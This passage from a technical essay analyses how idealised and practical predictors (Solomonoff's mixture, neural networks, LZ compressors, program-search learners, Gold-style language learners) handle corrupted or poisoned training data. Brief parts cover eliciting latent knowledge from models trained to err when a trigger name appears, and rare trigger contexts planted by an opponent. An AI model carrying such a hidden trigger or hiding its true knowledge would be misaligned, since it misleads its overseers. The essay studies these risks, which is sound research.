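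The Alignment Research Center has looked for penalties aimed more directly at the human simulator. A penalty on computing time fails if the predictor tracks the world in such detail that recognising a familiar object takes longer than simulating a person's guess. Another proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the answers a person would find plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some programming languages the reasonable account of a person is the shortest one, but whoever picks such a language has already made the normative assumption.

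### Whether trained networks follow description length

All of this applies to learners that weigh hypotheses by their length. Training a neural network adjusts the numbers in a circuit of fixed size and running time, and never compares programs of different lengths. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* nevertheless sketches an argument that, under some assumptions, such training crudely approximates universal induction, though its presenter says the derivation involves a lot of hand-waving.

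Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how networks treat regular errors. He trained language models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one. He measured the correct solution's share of the total probability given to it and every false solution his error generator could produce. A predictor that had learned only the frequencies would give it 50%, and a universal predictor should approach that. A network of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% when trained with random errors and 48.8% when the errors followed one consistent false rule. He attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

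So the network discounted random errors somewhat but not regular ones. Description length does not explain this pattern. When Krestnikov lengthened a false rule by having it store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, the correct solution's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. The share would have risen if the network had discounted longer false rules more heavily.

A further experiment, with a network of 474 million parameters, varied the rule that selected the false solution. When one visible digit determined it, the correct solution's share fell to 43.4%. When a fixed calculation on all the numbers in the problem determined it, the share was 54.8%, almost the same as the 54.9% for random errors. A short program can perform that calculation, so a universal predictor would learn it, but none of his networks did, up to 3 billion parameters. The effect depended on whether the network could learn the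 rule. In the one-digit case, the correct solution still had 65.1% when compared with only the false solution that the rule selected, so the 43.4% does not mean that the network found the error more likely. The lower share may reflect less confidence in the mathematics.

A network that reproduces regular errors may also keep the clean rule. B computes the clean symbol before altering it, so its program contains the clean rule. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models (2023)* describes language models trained to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear classifiers applied to the models' activations, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. A human simulator would be harder to correct in this way, because it can predict what a person would say without computing the true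 answer.

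## Predictors that only approximate the universal mixture

Krestnikov's networks never learned an error rule that a short program could compute, so a trained network is clearly not M. It may still come close to some mixture of sources. Li and Teng measure the distance in log loss and work out which of the ideal learner's guarantees survive. (Worked figures without a named author are again new calculations.)

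### Why log loss leads to a mixture

Suppose a programmer trains a network on sequences from many sources. For each training sequence, a computer picks a source ν with probability w(ν), draws a sequence from it, and adjusts the network to lower its log loss on that sequence. The network receives the symbols but not the name of the source, so its training data follow a single combined distribution:

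ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x).

If the network gives each sequence x the probability ρ(x), its average log loss is the entropy of ξ plus D(ξ‖ρ), the relative entropy between ξ and ρ in bits. The entropy doesn't depend on the network. The relative entropy is never negative and is zero only if ρ equals ξ. The network with the lowest possible loss therefore predicts exactly as the mixture does, which includes reweighting the sources after every symbol. The network's parameters are fixed after training, so it has to do this reweighting when it processes its context, the symbols it has read so far.

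If the sources are coins with biases drawn evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the best network predicts by Laplace's rule. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review experiments of this kind in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads symbols in order and updates an internal memory, matched the exact Bayesian forecasts for coins. In other experiments, where the coins' bias changed without warning, both LSTMs and transformers, the type used in most language models, came within about 0.01 natural units of the exact algorithm's total loss over 256 symbols. Both also dropped their old estimates quickly after a change.

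They could do so because their training data contained such changes. A perfectly trained network that had seen only coins with a fixed bias would recover from 1,000 false heads as slowly as Laplace's rule does.

### Training on the output of random programs

ξ comes near M only if the training data come from random programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated such data by feeding random instructions to a universal machine and recording the output, as in the coin-flip definition of M. Their programming language has seven instructions, and every string of them is a valid program. Since some programs run forever, they stopped each one after 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They prove that the distribution of the outputs approaches M as these limits grow.

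They trained LSTMs, transformers, plain recurrent networks, and recurrent networks with an added stack or tape for memory. They trained each type in three sizes for 500,000 steps, with 128 sequences per step. They also trained networks on two easier kinds of data, Markov sources and a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string. In the Markov sources, the next symbol depends on a varying number of preceding ones. An exact Bayesian predictor exists for these sources.

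On the Markov sources, the largest transformers and LSTMs matched the exact predictor. No exact comparison was possible on the program outputs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on M's loss, based on the length of the program that generated each sequence, with redundant instructions removed. All the networks had losses below this bound, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call it loose, so this result is little evidence of how close the networks came to M. Larger networks had lower losses, and transformers trained on program outputs did slightly better than chance on the algorithmic tasks, which they had never seen.

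Unlike an exact mixture, the networks were less reliable on longer sequences. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested them on 1,024 symbols, the transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, and their errors were often ten times those of the other network types.

Most random programs print uninteresting output, and only about one in 5,000 produced an irregular pattern. Drawing the instructions from a simple statistical model of the interesting programs raised that share to 2.5%. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that such a bias preserves universality, because the new distribution is the M of another universal machine. The proof requires mild conditions, mainly that every finite string of instructions keeps a positive probability.

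Later work suggests that the bias matters a lot in practice. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passed random characters through randomly initialised networks several times and trained a transformer on the results. Without further training, the transformer predicted six simple test datasets better than chance, and larger models did better. His theoretical argument applies dominance to a mixture over a restricted class of programs. This mixture is not universal, but it still converges on data from that class.

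In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to write the programs and rewarded it for output that helped the first network learn. The first network's predictions of natural text, images and audio improved steadily with computing power, and much faster than with programs from a fixed distribution. Among 164 million programs from the fixed distribution, the researchers found some that produced arithmetic sequences but none that produced Fibonacci or geometric ones. All their models had fewer than 25 million parameters.

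### Language models as mixtures

Language models learn from human writing rather than from random programs, but *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they approximate M. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that log loss only fits the distribution of the training data and does not itself favour short programs. The derivation above supports them on this point, since the weights w come entirely from the data.

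They also ran a test based on dominance. The Krichevsky–Trofimov code is similar to Laplace's rule but adds ½ to each count instead of 1. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.1 can never lose more than the code does by over log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. On streams of digits from small programs, none of 26 language-model versions stayed within that limit. After 24 symbols, the best was 4.5 bits behind the code and the median was 36.5 bits behind.

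A weight of 0.1 is high for a model that must also allow for words and punctuation. Three of the versions settled at 7 to 13 bits behind over 256 symbols, which is consistent with a mixture that gives the code a weight between about 1/100 and 1/8,000. Others kept falling further behind, which no mixture that includes the code can do indefinitely.

Genewein and colleagues report other systematic departures from Bayesian behaviour in large language models. They point out that the theory offers no guarantees outside the training distribution, and they list practical bounds on the gap between a network and the exact mixture as an open problem.

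### A small average gap can hide a large error

Li and Teng assume that the gap is small on average, so that D(ξ‖ρ) is at most η bits in total over the whole sequence. They then ask how well ρ predicts one source μ with prior weight w. Its cumulative error is at most

ln 2 · (√log₂(1/w) + √(η/w))².

This bound is of order log(1/w) + η/w. When η = 0, it reduces to ln 2 · log₂(1/w), the usual bound for an exact mixture.

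The proof splits the error into two parts. The squared gaps between μ and ξ add up to at most ln 2 · log₂(1/w), by the standard theorem. The squared gaps between ξ and ρ add up to at most η ln 2 when averaged over sequences drawn from ξ. Here the sequences come from μ, but since ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x), averaging over μ instead raises that limit by at most a factor of 1/w, to (η/w) ln 2. The bound contains square roots because the triangle inequality applies to the square roots of these totals.

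Li and Teng show that the term η/w is unavoidable. They take a source that prints one fixed sequence, and a beginning y of that sequence to which the mixture gives a small probability q. The approximate predictor copies the mixture except at the N steps after y, where it gives each symbol a probability of ½ as long as the sequence continues as the source would print it.

Each change adds at most one bit to the relative entropy at that step. This affects the average gap only when the mixture produces y, which happens with probability q, so N changes add at most qN bits. The predictor can make η/q such changes and keep the added gap within the allowed η bits. But the chosen source always produces y, and every changed forecast has a squared error of ½.

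If η = 0.01, w = 2^(−20) (about one in a million), and q is about equal to w, the predictor can forecast at random for 10,485 steps, with a total squared error of about 5,240. The worst-case error lies between that and the upper bound of about 7,900. The exact mixture loses at most 20 bits on this source and makes at most 20 wrong guesses. If the approximate predictor gives the correct symbol a probability slightly below ½, a learner that always names the more likely symbol will be wrong about 10,000 times in a row.

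| Weight of the source | Limit on squared error, exact mixture | Possible squared error, approximation with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 7 | 5 |
| 2^(−20) | 14 | 5,200 |
| 2^(−30) | 21 | 5 million |
| 2^(−40) | 28 | 5 billion |

(The last column counts only the changed steps and assumes that q equals w.)

For M, Li and Teng prove that infinitely many sources have a suitable beginning. They build this beginning from m ones, a zero, and m more bits chosen so that the whole string has no description shorter than m bits. The source prints this string and then zeros for ever. M gives the string a probability of about 2^(−K), which is also roughly the weight of the source. The possible error therefore grows like η·2^K, while the exact predictor's error limit grows like K.

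Such failures barely affect the error averaged over sources by prior weight. A squared error of 5,240 on a source of weight 2^(−20) adds 0.005 to that average. On average, ρ's excess error over ξ equals the cumulative squared gap between their forecasts, which is at most η ln 2, or 0.007 here. This holds because the mixture's forecast at each step is the weighted mean of the sources' forecasts, and the mean squared distance from those forecasts to any number is their variance plus the squared distance from that number to their mean. A network can therefore score almost perfectly on tests drawn like its training data while guessing at random on one source in a million.

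A good predictor can do very badly on unfamiliar data. Genewein and colleagues' review describes a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on text, whose predictions encoded text at 17% of its original size but image data at 216%. A universal predictor could never do so badly on a long file, because its mixture contains the fair coin, which encodes any file at 100% of its size. Text-trained models with billions of parameters encoded the images at between 48% and 62%.

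The choice η = 0.01 is realistic for the small networks that learned to track changing coins, but it is probably too small for a language model. Because η is the total loss over the sequence, an average loss of 0.001 bits per symbol over 100,000 symbols gives η = 100.

Approximation also makes the choice of universal machine more important. If two machines' description lengths differ by at most c bits, a predictor trained for one and tested on the other's mixture has an average excess error of order c + 4^c·η. With c = 10 and η = 0.01, the second term is about 10,000.

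### Learning from a finite number of sequences

So far we have taken η as given. Li and Teng also consider a predictor learned from m training sequences of length n. Let η_rep be the gap that remains for the best predictor the network can represent, and let η_opt be the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum. The probability that D(ξ‖ρ) exceeds η_rep + η_opt by any fixed margin falls exponentially as m grows.

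Its expected value can still be infinite, however large m is. In their example, the data are single tosses of a fair coin, and the learner can choose between "always 0" and a coin that shows 1 a quarter of the time. If all m training tosses are 0, which happens with probability 2^(−m), the learner chooses "always 0" and then has an infinite loss on the first 1.

Squared error avoids this problem because it can't exceed 2 per step. Li and Teng prove that the expected excess error, averaged over the sources, is at most

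η_rep + η_opt + C·n·e^(−cm),

where C and c depend on ξ and on n.

This is reassuring about the form of the result, but their proof requires an impractical number of training sequences. In it, c is proportional to the square of the probability of the rarest possible training sequence. If every binary sequence of length 256 can occur, the rarest has a probability of at most 2^(−256), so the last term becomes small only after more than 2^500 training sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues' training runs used 64 million. Networks evidently learn from far fewer sequences than the proof requires, but the theorem does not explain why. It also assumes that training and test sequences have the same length, so it does not cover the transformers' failures after symbol 256.

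### A corrupted context is a rare prefix

Li and Teng do not discuss corrupted data, so what follows is an inference from their construction. After a junk string x of length l, the exact universal predictor recovers with about K(l) bits of extra loss, because the tiny probability M(x) cancels out in the proof. An approximation loses this protection, because a small average gap between it and the exact predictor restricts its forecasts after x only in proportion to the probability of x, which is almost zero for junk.

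A particular string of 40 random bits has a probability of about 2^(−40). With η = 0.01, an approximate predictor may forecast at random for about 11 billion symbols after it, even if a simple pattern follows. For the exact predictor, 40 junk symbols add only about 11 bits to the limit, apart from constants. Each source in Li and Teng's proof looks just like this kind of corruption, because it prints an incompressible string and then zeros forever.

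A single flipped bit can turn an ordinary context into a rare one, because after a long regular sequence M assigns a probability near 2^(−20) to a flip at a typical position among the first million.

Such failures are consistent with the theorem, but it does not imply that they will occur. A real network might handle strange contexts well because of its architecture, and only experiments can show whether it does. The results for networks trained on changing coins suggest that including damaged sequences in the training data could help. Li and Teng's distribution-shift theorem supports this. If a type of source makes up a share λ of the training sequences, the extra error on that type is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the type was before.

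Suppose 1% of the training sequences begin with random junk and continue with clean data. With η = 0.01, the total squared error on such sequences is at most about 9, relative to a forecaster who knows how they were made. This bound is an average over all possible junk, so it offers little protection against an opponent who searches for the one string in a million after which the network fails.

Li and Teng suggest two other remedies. If developers can sort the training sequences into categories, they can train the network to keep its largest gap in any category small. The average excess error within a category then depends on that category's gap and no longer on its share of the data. They could also minimise the average of the squared log loss, which penalises rare, very large losses more heavily. This replaces the term η/w with √(η/w), so 10,000 becomes 100. But η now measures the excess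 in squared loss, which may be harder to keep small, and the bound gains a term that grows like the logarithm of the sequence length.

### Foreign sequences and errors inside sequences

The remaining case is corruption in the training data. Suppose a fraction λ of the training sequences comes from foreign sources and the rest are intact. The network then approaches the mixture (1 − λ)ξ + λξ′, where ξ′ is the distribution of the foreign sequences. Li and Teng analyse the same mixture for fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model on new tasks and mix in some of the old data so that it does not forget. Treating the new tasks as corruption is an inference, but the mathematics is unchanged. The extra error on clean sources, averaged by their original weights, is of order

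log(1/(1 − λ)) + η/(1 − λ).

| Foreign share λ | First term, in bits | Second term, for η = 0.01 | Limit on extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

(The limit is for a whole sequence, however long, and uses the theorem's exact formula, ln 2 · (√first term + √second term)².)

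Even if nine in ten training sequences are foreign, the extra error over a whole clean sequence is small, at most about 3. The content of the foreign sequences does not matter, provided that training still brings the network within η of the new mixture. That condition is harder to meet when a network of limited size has to fit a lot of foreign material. Because the limit is an average over clean sequences, it barely constrains the error in contexts that clean sequences rarely contain, such as one with an opponent's trigger in it.

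The added loss is small because the context usually identifies which kind of sequence the network is processing. The first term is the loss added before that happens. Once the context has ruled out the foreign sources, they no longer affect the forecasts.

Errors scattered inside the sequences leave few of them intact, and the argument relies on intact sequences. If noise flips 1% of the symbols independently, the share of sequences of n symbols that remain intact is 0.99^n. For 256 symbols that is 7.6%, which still gives a limit of about 4. For 4,096 symbols the share is about 2^(−59), and the second term alone is above 10^15. If the same proportion of bad symbols were confined to 1% of the sequences, the limit would be 0.03.

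For random flips, this limit greatly overstates the harm to an exact mixture. Once it has identified a simple clean sequence, such a mixture still gives the correct symbol the highest probability at every step, and its squared error over 4,096 symbols is only about 0.8. The limit is so large because the predictor only approximates the mixture. A long error-free sequence is a rare prefix for a network trained on noisy data, so a small average gap hardly restricts the network's forecasts on such a sequence.

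Patterned errors are worse, because if every training sequence contains them, the context never shows that the network is reading a clean sequence.

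## Compressors and program-search learners

Neural networks are not the only practical approximations to M. File compressors also assign probabilities to sequences, although few people use them for that, and one misplaced bit can harm some of them far more than it harms M. Other learners search directly for short programs, as Solomonoff intended, and they pay for bad data in computing time. (Calculations without a named author are new here as well.)

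A predictor can be turned into a compressor by dividing the interval from 0 to 1. The encoder first divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part for the symbol that occurred, divides that part in the same way for the second symbol, and so on. After a string x, the remaining interval has width p(x), and a binary fraction of at most −log₂ p(x) + 2 digits can identify it. A receiver who runs the same predictor can then recover x from the fraction. The code length therefore equals the log loss to within two bits. In the first example, the noisy alternating process had a log loss of 5.6 bits on the sixteen symbols, so it would compress them into seven bits.

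A compressor can also be converted into a predictor. If its codes are self-delimiting, like the programs that define K, and it encodes x in L(x) bits, then 2^(−L(x)) can serve as the probability of x. The log loss on x is then L(x), so a compressor that needs more bits for a record predicts that record worse.

An ideal compressor's code length is K. By the patch argument, changing one of n symbols raises K by at most about log₂ n bits, or about 30 bits for a billion symbols. A patch of the same size undoes the change, so K can't fall by more than that either. Adding a bit at the front changes K by at most a constant, because the bit's position needs no description.

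### One extra bit at the front

LZ78, which Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel published in 1978, is much less stable. It cuts a record into blocks from left to right. Each block is the shortest stretch that is not already a block, so it consists of an earlier block and one more symbol. The compressor encodes each block as the number of the earlier block and the new symbol, so fewer blocks mean a shorter code.

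Take the 28 symbols

0010110110011000110000110001

which are the successive beginnings of the word 0110001, written one after another. LZ78 cuts the record into exactly these beginnings. If we add a 0 at the front, it needs almost twice as many blocks.

| Record | LZ78 blocks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 01, 011, 0110, 01100, 011000, 0110001 | 7 |
| With an extra 0 in front | 0, 00, 1, 01, 10, 11, 001, 100, 011, 000, 0110, 001 | 12 |

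(The last block may repeat an earlier one, because the record ends there.)

In the original record, every block starts at the first symbol of the word, so each one can extend the one before. With the extra 0, the second block crosses an old boundary, and later blocks start at various points inside the word. A block that starts at the third symbol usually doesn't help encode one that starts at the fifth, so the compressor has to build separate entries for each starting point. After six blocks, it has only listed all the strings of one or two symbols.

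Lagarde and Perifel (2017), in *Lempel-Ziv*, proved how much the extra bit can worsen compression. They built long records in the same way from words in which every pattern of a given length occurs exactly once, so that different starting points have little in common. In a simulation with about 8 million symbols, the extra bit raised the number of blocks from about 4,100 to more than 200,000. If the size of each block in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of blocks, the average loss rises from about 0.006 bits per symbol to more than 0.4. On the same measure, their theorem guarantees that there is a record of a billion symbols with a compressed size of at most 960,000 bits without the extra bit and at least 3,800,000 with it. The simulation suggests that the true gap is much wider, and they say they did not try to find the best constants.

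They also settled a question known as the one-bit catastrophe by proving that there is an infinite sequence whose LZ78 compression ratio tends to zero, but which becomes incompressible when a single bit is added at the front. "Incompressible" here means only that the ratio doesn't fall below 1/6,075 in the long run. Even so, the loss per symbol of a predictor based on LZ78 would tend to zero on the original sequence but not on the one with the added bit. M's total loss on the two sequences differs by at most a constant number of bits.

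The damage has an upper limit. If LZ78 cuts a record of n symbols into C blocks, then after the addition of one bit at the front it needs at most

3√(nC)

blocks. Most of the new blocks lie inside old ones. Every stretch inside an old block is the end of some old block, because the beginnings of a block are blocks too, so there are at most C different stretches of any given length. LZ78 can't use the same block twice, which forces it to move on to longer stretches, and this keeps the number of such blocks below 2√(nC). The new blocks that run across an old boundary number at most C, which is no more than √(nC).

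For the simulated record, the limit is about 550,000 blocks, which is more than any record of that length can need, so the limit is informative only for longer records. It does imply that a record with far fewer than n/(log n)² blocks stays compressible. Lagarde and Perifel show that the limit is correct up to a constant factor, even for the records that LZ78 compresses best. Those records start with about √(2n) blocks and can end up with on the order of n^(3/4).

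### Copying from any earlier point

LZ77, which the same two authors published a year earlier, is the basis of gzip and the PNG image format. It also cuts the record from left to right, but each piece, called a phrase, is the longest stretch that has occurred *anywhere* earlier, plus one new symbol. The compressor writes down where the earlier copy starts, how long it is, and the new symbol. The earlier copy may overlap the new phrase.

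On the 28 symbols above, LZ77 produces seven phrases:

0, 01, 011, 01100, 11000, 110000, 110001.

With the extra 0 in front, the second phrase becomes 001 and the others stay as they are, so the number is still seven.

LZ77 can copy earlier text starting from any position. An extra symbol shifts the boundaries between phrases, but the old text is still available, so the compressor can resume copying it after the damage. LZ78 can reuse only whole blocks, so when the boundaries shift, the whole set of blocks it can reuse changes, which shifts the later boundaries again.

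Bathie, Lagarde and Zemmari (2026), in *The k-bit Sensitivity of LZ77*, prove that if a record has C phrases and someone replaces k of its symbols, the new record has at most

3C + 4k

phrases. Earlier work had shown that a single edit can at most double the number. Applying that result k times would give only 2^k·C, and since k edits can cut a phrase into k + 1 pieces, Bathie and colleagues had expected a factor that grows with k. It doesn't grow because the compressor can learn a damaged passage again. Suppose the record repeats a long passage many times, and someone alters ten symbols in the first copy. When LZ77 reaches the second copy, it has to stop at each of the ten places. The third copy is easy, because the compressor can take it whole from the second.

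An old edit can therefore damage a phrase only if the phrase covers a stretch around the edited symbol that has not yet appeared in a later clean passage. About L²/2 different stretches of at most L symbols cover a given position, so if many phrases are damaged, many of them must be long, and the record can hold only a limited number of long phrases. This is roughly why one substitution can cut at most on the order of n^(2/3) phrases in a record of n symbols. Bathie and colleagues prove a bound that comes to about 4 million phrases in a record of a billion symbols. If the record already had many more phrases than that, the relative change is small, so the factors of 2 and 3 can occur only in records that compress well.

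Even LZ77 can do much worse than the ideal. Suppose a record of a billion symbols has only 1,000 phrases. Ten substitutions add at most about 280 bits, plus small terms, to its ideal description, but they may raise the number of LZ77 phrases to as many as 3,040. At about 60 bits per phrase for position and length, the 2,040 extra phrases take over 120,000 bits. The bound is nearly tight, so records near this worst case exist for suitable values of k, but ordinary files need not behave like them.

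M avoids the one-bit catastrophe because it also contains a predictor that skips the first symbol and applies LZ78 to the rest. A programmer could similarly protect LZ78 by mixing several copies that start at different points. On the record with the extra bit, the mixture would lose only a few bits more than plain LZ78 loses on the original. It would need more time and memory, because every copy needs its own dictionary. A less demanding method looks one step ahead before choosing where the next block should start, and Bathie and colleagues report that it has improved compression by up to 35% on DNA and medical data. They note that similar catastrophes affect the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a reordering of the symbols that other compressors use.

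### Ordered lessons

Solomonoff wanted to use compression inside a learner that searches for programs. He used the term "training sequence" for an ordered series of problems, each a small step beyond the ones before it. *An Inductive Inference Machine* (Solomonoff, 1956) already used the term for the worked arithmetic examples that teach a simple rule-learning machine. In that design, one counterexample reduces a rule's usefulness to zero, so one wrong sum among the examples could eliminate a correct rule, as an error does in the Halving Algorithm. As a remedy, he suggests in the preface using statistical training sequences and asking for probabilities as answers. The selected bibliography *Ray Solomonoff* lists an August 1982 progress report titled *Perfect Training Sequences and the Costs of Corruption*.

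Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* describes a later version of the learner. Each problem consists of inputs with their correct outputs, and the learner searches for a program that turns the inputs into the outputs. It assigns a probability to every program it could write, and after each success it raises the probabilities of the useful parts.

The learner uses a search procedure that Leonid Levin devised. It sets a small time limit T and runs each candidate program for a share of T equal to the program's probability. If no program gives the right outputs within its share, the learner doubles T and starts again. Since the probabilities add up to at most 1, each round takes at most T. A program with probability p that needs time t to run and check gets enough time once T reaches t/p. Apart from a small constant factor, then, the search takes

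t/p.

Solomonoff called this quantity the conceptual jump size. If the program is b bits long under the learner's current probabilities, then p is 2^(−b), and the search takes about 2^b times as long as running the program once.

In his own example, a program takes a millionth of a second to test and has a probability of 10^(−16), so the search takes about 330 years. If the learner can compress its programs to half their length, the probability rises to 10^(−8), and the search takes 1.7 minutes. He proposed to find such regularities by running a standard compressor on the solutions found so far and using it to predict the next one. If a corrupted history spoiled this compression, the search would again take 330 years, so the stability of compressors matters in practice for such a learner. *Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) reports that a strong general-purpose compressor produced mostly programs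 with invalid syntax. Özkural's own system instead assigns probabilities to the grammar rules of a programming language.

The order of the lessons matters because it breaks a long search into short ones. Solomonoff (1979), in *LevinSearch79*, planned for steps of about 10 bits, or perhaps 20. Ten 10-bit searches take about 10 × 2^10, or 10,240, times the running time of a program, while a single 100-bit search would take about 10^30 times as long as the program. M would gain nothing from such steps because its definition puts no limit on computing time. Solomonoff called the training sequence "perhaps the most critical component of all" in the abstract of a 2002 report, which appears in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*.

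Özkural (2011), in *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning*, tested whether storing information from solved problems helps with later ones. His program searched for short Scheme functions, using 144 processor cores. After solving a problem, it raised the probabilities of the grammar rules in the solution and stored the solution itself, so that later programs could call it. It also stored reusable patterns and recurring pieces of code. He ran the same six problems in the same order, with and without these updates.

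| Problem | Seconds without stored lessons | Seconds with stored lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Square of a number | 16 | 15 |
| Sum of two numbers | 20 | 8 |
| Test for zero | 8 | 3 |
| Fourth power | 1,760 | 6 |
| Logical "not both" | 3,497 | 210 |
| Logical "one but not both" | 1,849 | 4 |
| All six | 7,150 | 245 |

(The first row and the slower time for the fourth power follow from the totals.)

The whole course ran 29 times faster with stored lessons. For the fourth power, the learner found a program that called its earlier solution for squares twice. This made the search 272 times faster and cut t/p by a factor of about 2,100, or 11 bits. On a shorter course of three very easy problems, the total time fell only from 17 seconds to 10. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, an earlier system of the same kind, searched 1,000 times faster when it reused previous solutions.

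In *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, Özkural (2011) calculates that if an earlier solution and a new one share b bits of information, storing the first can speed up the search for the second by a factor of up to 2^b. He adds that the real gain is smaller because recalling a stored solution also takes time.

### What a spoiled lesson costs

Özkural's lessons were all correct, but the same formula gives the slowdown from a bad one. Suppose a problem has a 20-bit solution, which a concept from an earlier lesson shortens to 8 bits. The search then takes about 2^8, or 256, times the solution's running time. If an error in the earlier lesson keeps the learner from storing the concept, the search takes about 2^20, or roughly a million, times the running time, which is 2^12 = 4,096 times as long. If the solution runs in one millisecond, the search takes about 17 minutes instead of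 a quarter of a second.

The same damage would barely affect a predictor with unlimited computing power. If the predictor had to work out the missing concept itself, the bound on its log loss would rise by 12 bits in total. Each extra bit of description length adds only a constant amount to the error bounds but doubles the search time.

If the learner searches for the full 17 minutes, it finds a solution that contains the missing concept, stores it, and can go on with the course. If it gives up after one minute, it stores nothing, and the next lesson may need two missing concepts. If each again adds 12 bits, the next solution has 32 bits instead of 8, and finding it takes about 50 days. Every further lesson that builds on the last multiplies the search time by another 4,096.

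A single wrong output can rule out the correct program and make a replacement much slower to find. Suppose the lesson on squares consists of the pairs 0 → 0, 2 → 4 and 3 → 9, and someone records the 9 as an 8. The squaring program now fails the test. A program that squares every number except 3 would pass, but if the exception adds 15 bits to the program, the search takes about 33,000 times longer, and the learner will probably run out of time.

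If the 9 becomes a 6 instead, the lesson is consistent with doubling. The learner quickly finds a doubling program and stores it in place of the squaring program. In Özkural's system, the newest solution gets half of the probability reserved for stored solutions, so a useless entry halves the probability of all the older ones until later updates correct it. This adds one bit to any program that recalls an older solution and doubles the time to find it. Losing the squaring program does much more harm, because Özkural's learner found the fourth power in 6 seconds with it, but the search could take up to half an hour without it.

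Trainers can detect some of these failures. Solomonoff points out that a trainer who knows one solution to an early problem can calculate t/p for it, which gives an upper limit on the search time. A search that runs well past this limit is a sign that the lesson contains an error or that the learner lacks a concept it should have. The check would catch the 8 in the example but not the 6, because the learner finds the doubling program within the limit. More pairs, such as 5 → 25, would protect against that by ruling out doubling.

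A more tolerant test would also help with isolated errors. In a passage quoted in Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Alex Solomonoff suggests accepting a short program that reproduces "enough" of the data. The squaring program would then pass the lesson with the 8 if the lesson had enough correct pairs. But the learner would have to decide how many errors to allow, and a lenient test on three pairs would also accept many wrong programs.

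Trainers can also repair the learner afterwards. They can write the missing function into its programming language by hand, a step that Solomonoff called "brain surgery" and hoped to avoid. He also noted that simple update rules make it easy to merge the probabilities of machines that have taken different courses. If a second machine learned the concept from a sound copy of the lesson, averaging the two machines' probabilities equally would give every program at least half the probability it has on the second machine. The search in the example would then take at most twice as long as it should, instead of 4,096 times as long.

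## Learning a language from a contaminated list of examples

A good order of lessons saved computing time for Solomonoff's program-search learner. Order can matter just as much to a learner with unlimited time if an opponent controls it. Mark Gold introduced the standard model of this in 1967. In his model, a language is a set of strings. The learner knows a collection of possible languages, and an opponent picks one as the target. The opponent then lists the target's strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a language. If it eventually names the target and never changes its answer again, it has identified the target in the limit.

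Unlike the universal predictor, this learner assigns no probabilities and gets no credit for being nearly right. It also doesn't have to forecast the list, whose order need not follow any computable rule. (Worked examples without a named author are again new.)

### How the order decides what can be learned

Suppose the strings are the positive whole numbers, and the collection contains the set of all numbers and, for every n, the set of all numbers except n. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) describes how an opponent can defeat any learner on this collection. The opponent lists 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner names the full set. It then skips the next number, say 8, and continues from 9 until the learner names "all but 8". Now it lists 8, carries on in order until the learner names the full set again, and skips another number.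 If the learner ever stops changing its answer, the opponent keeps listing numbers as before and the answer stays wrong; otherwise, the learner never settles on an answer.

No finite part of a list can show that the list is missing nothing. In 1980, Dana Angluin gave an exact condition for when a collection of languages can still be learned, which *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates. Every language in the collection needs a finite "tell-tale" set of its own strings that no smaller language in the collection contains in full. The set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers also fits inside "all but n" for some larger n.

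The problem would disappear if the opponent had to list every string and label it as inside or outside the target. Gold proved that a learner could then identify the target in any countable collection, meaning one whose languages we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. The languages that computer programs can recognise form such a collection, since we can number the programs.

### One false string

Without the full set, every language in the collection lacks exactly one number. A learner can then easily identify the target from a clean list by guessing the language that lacks the smallest number not yet listed. If the target is "all but 8", this guess is right as soon as 1 to 7 have appeared.

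If the opponent can add a single false string without marking it, a list of all the numbers is a valid list for every language in the collection, as Li and colleagues point out. For "all but 8" the false string is 8, for "all but 9" it is 9, and the learner reads the same list whatever the target is. The two recorders in the first section posed the same problem, since identical observations were compatible with different clean sources. More generally, if two languages each lack at most k strings of the other, a list of every string in either language contains at most k false strings whichever is the target, and a learner given that list can never determine which one it is.

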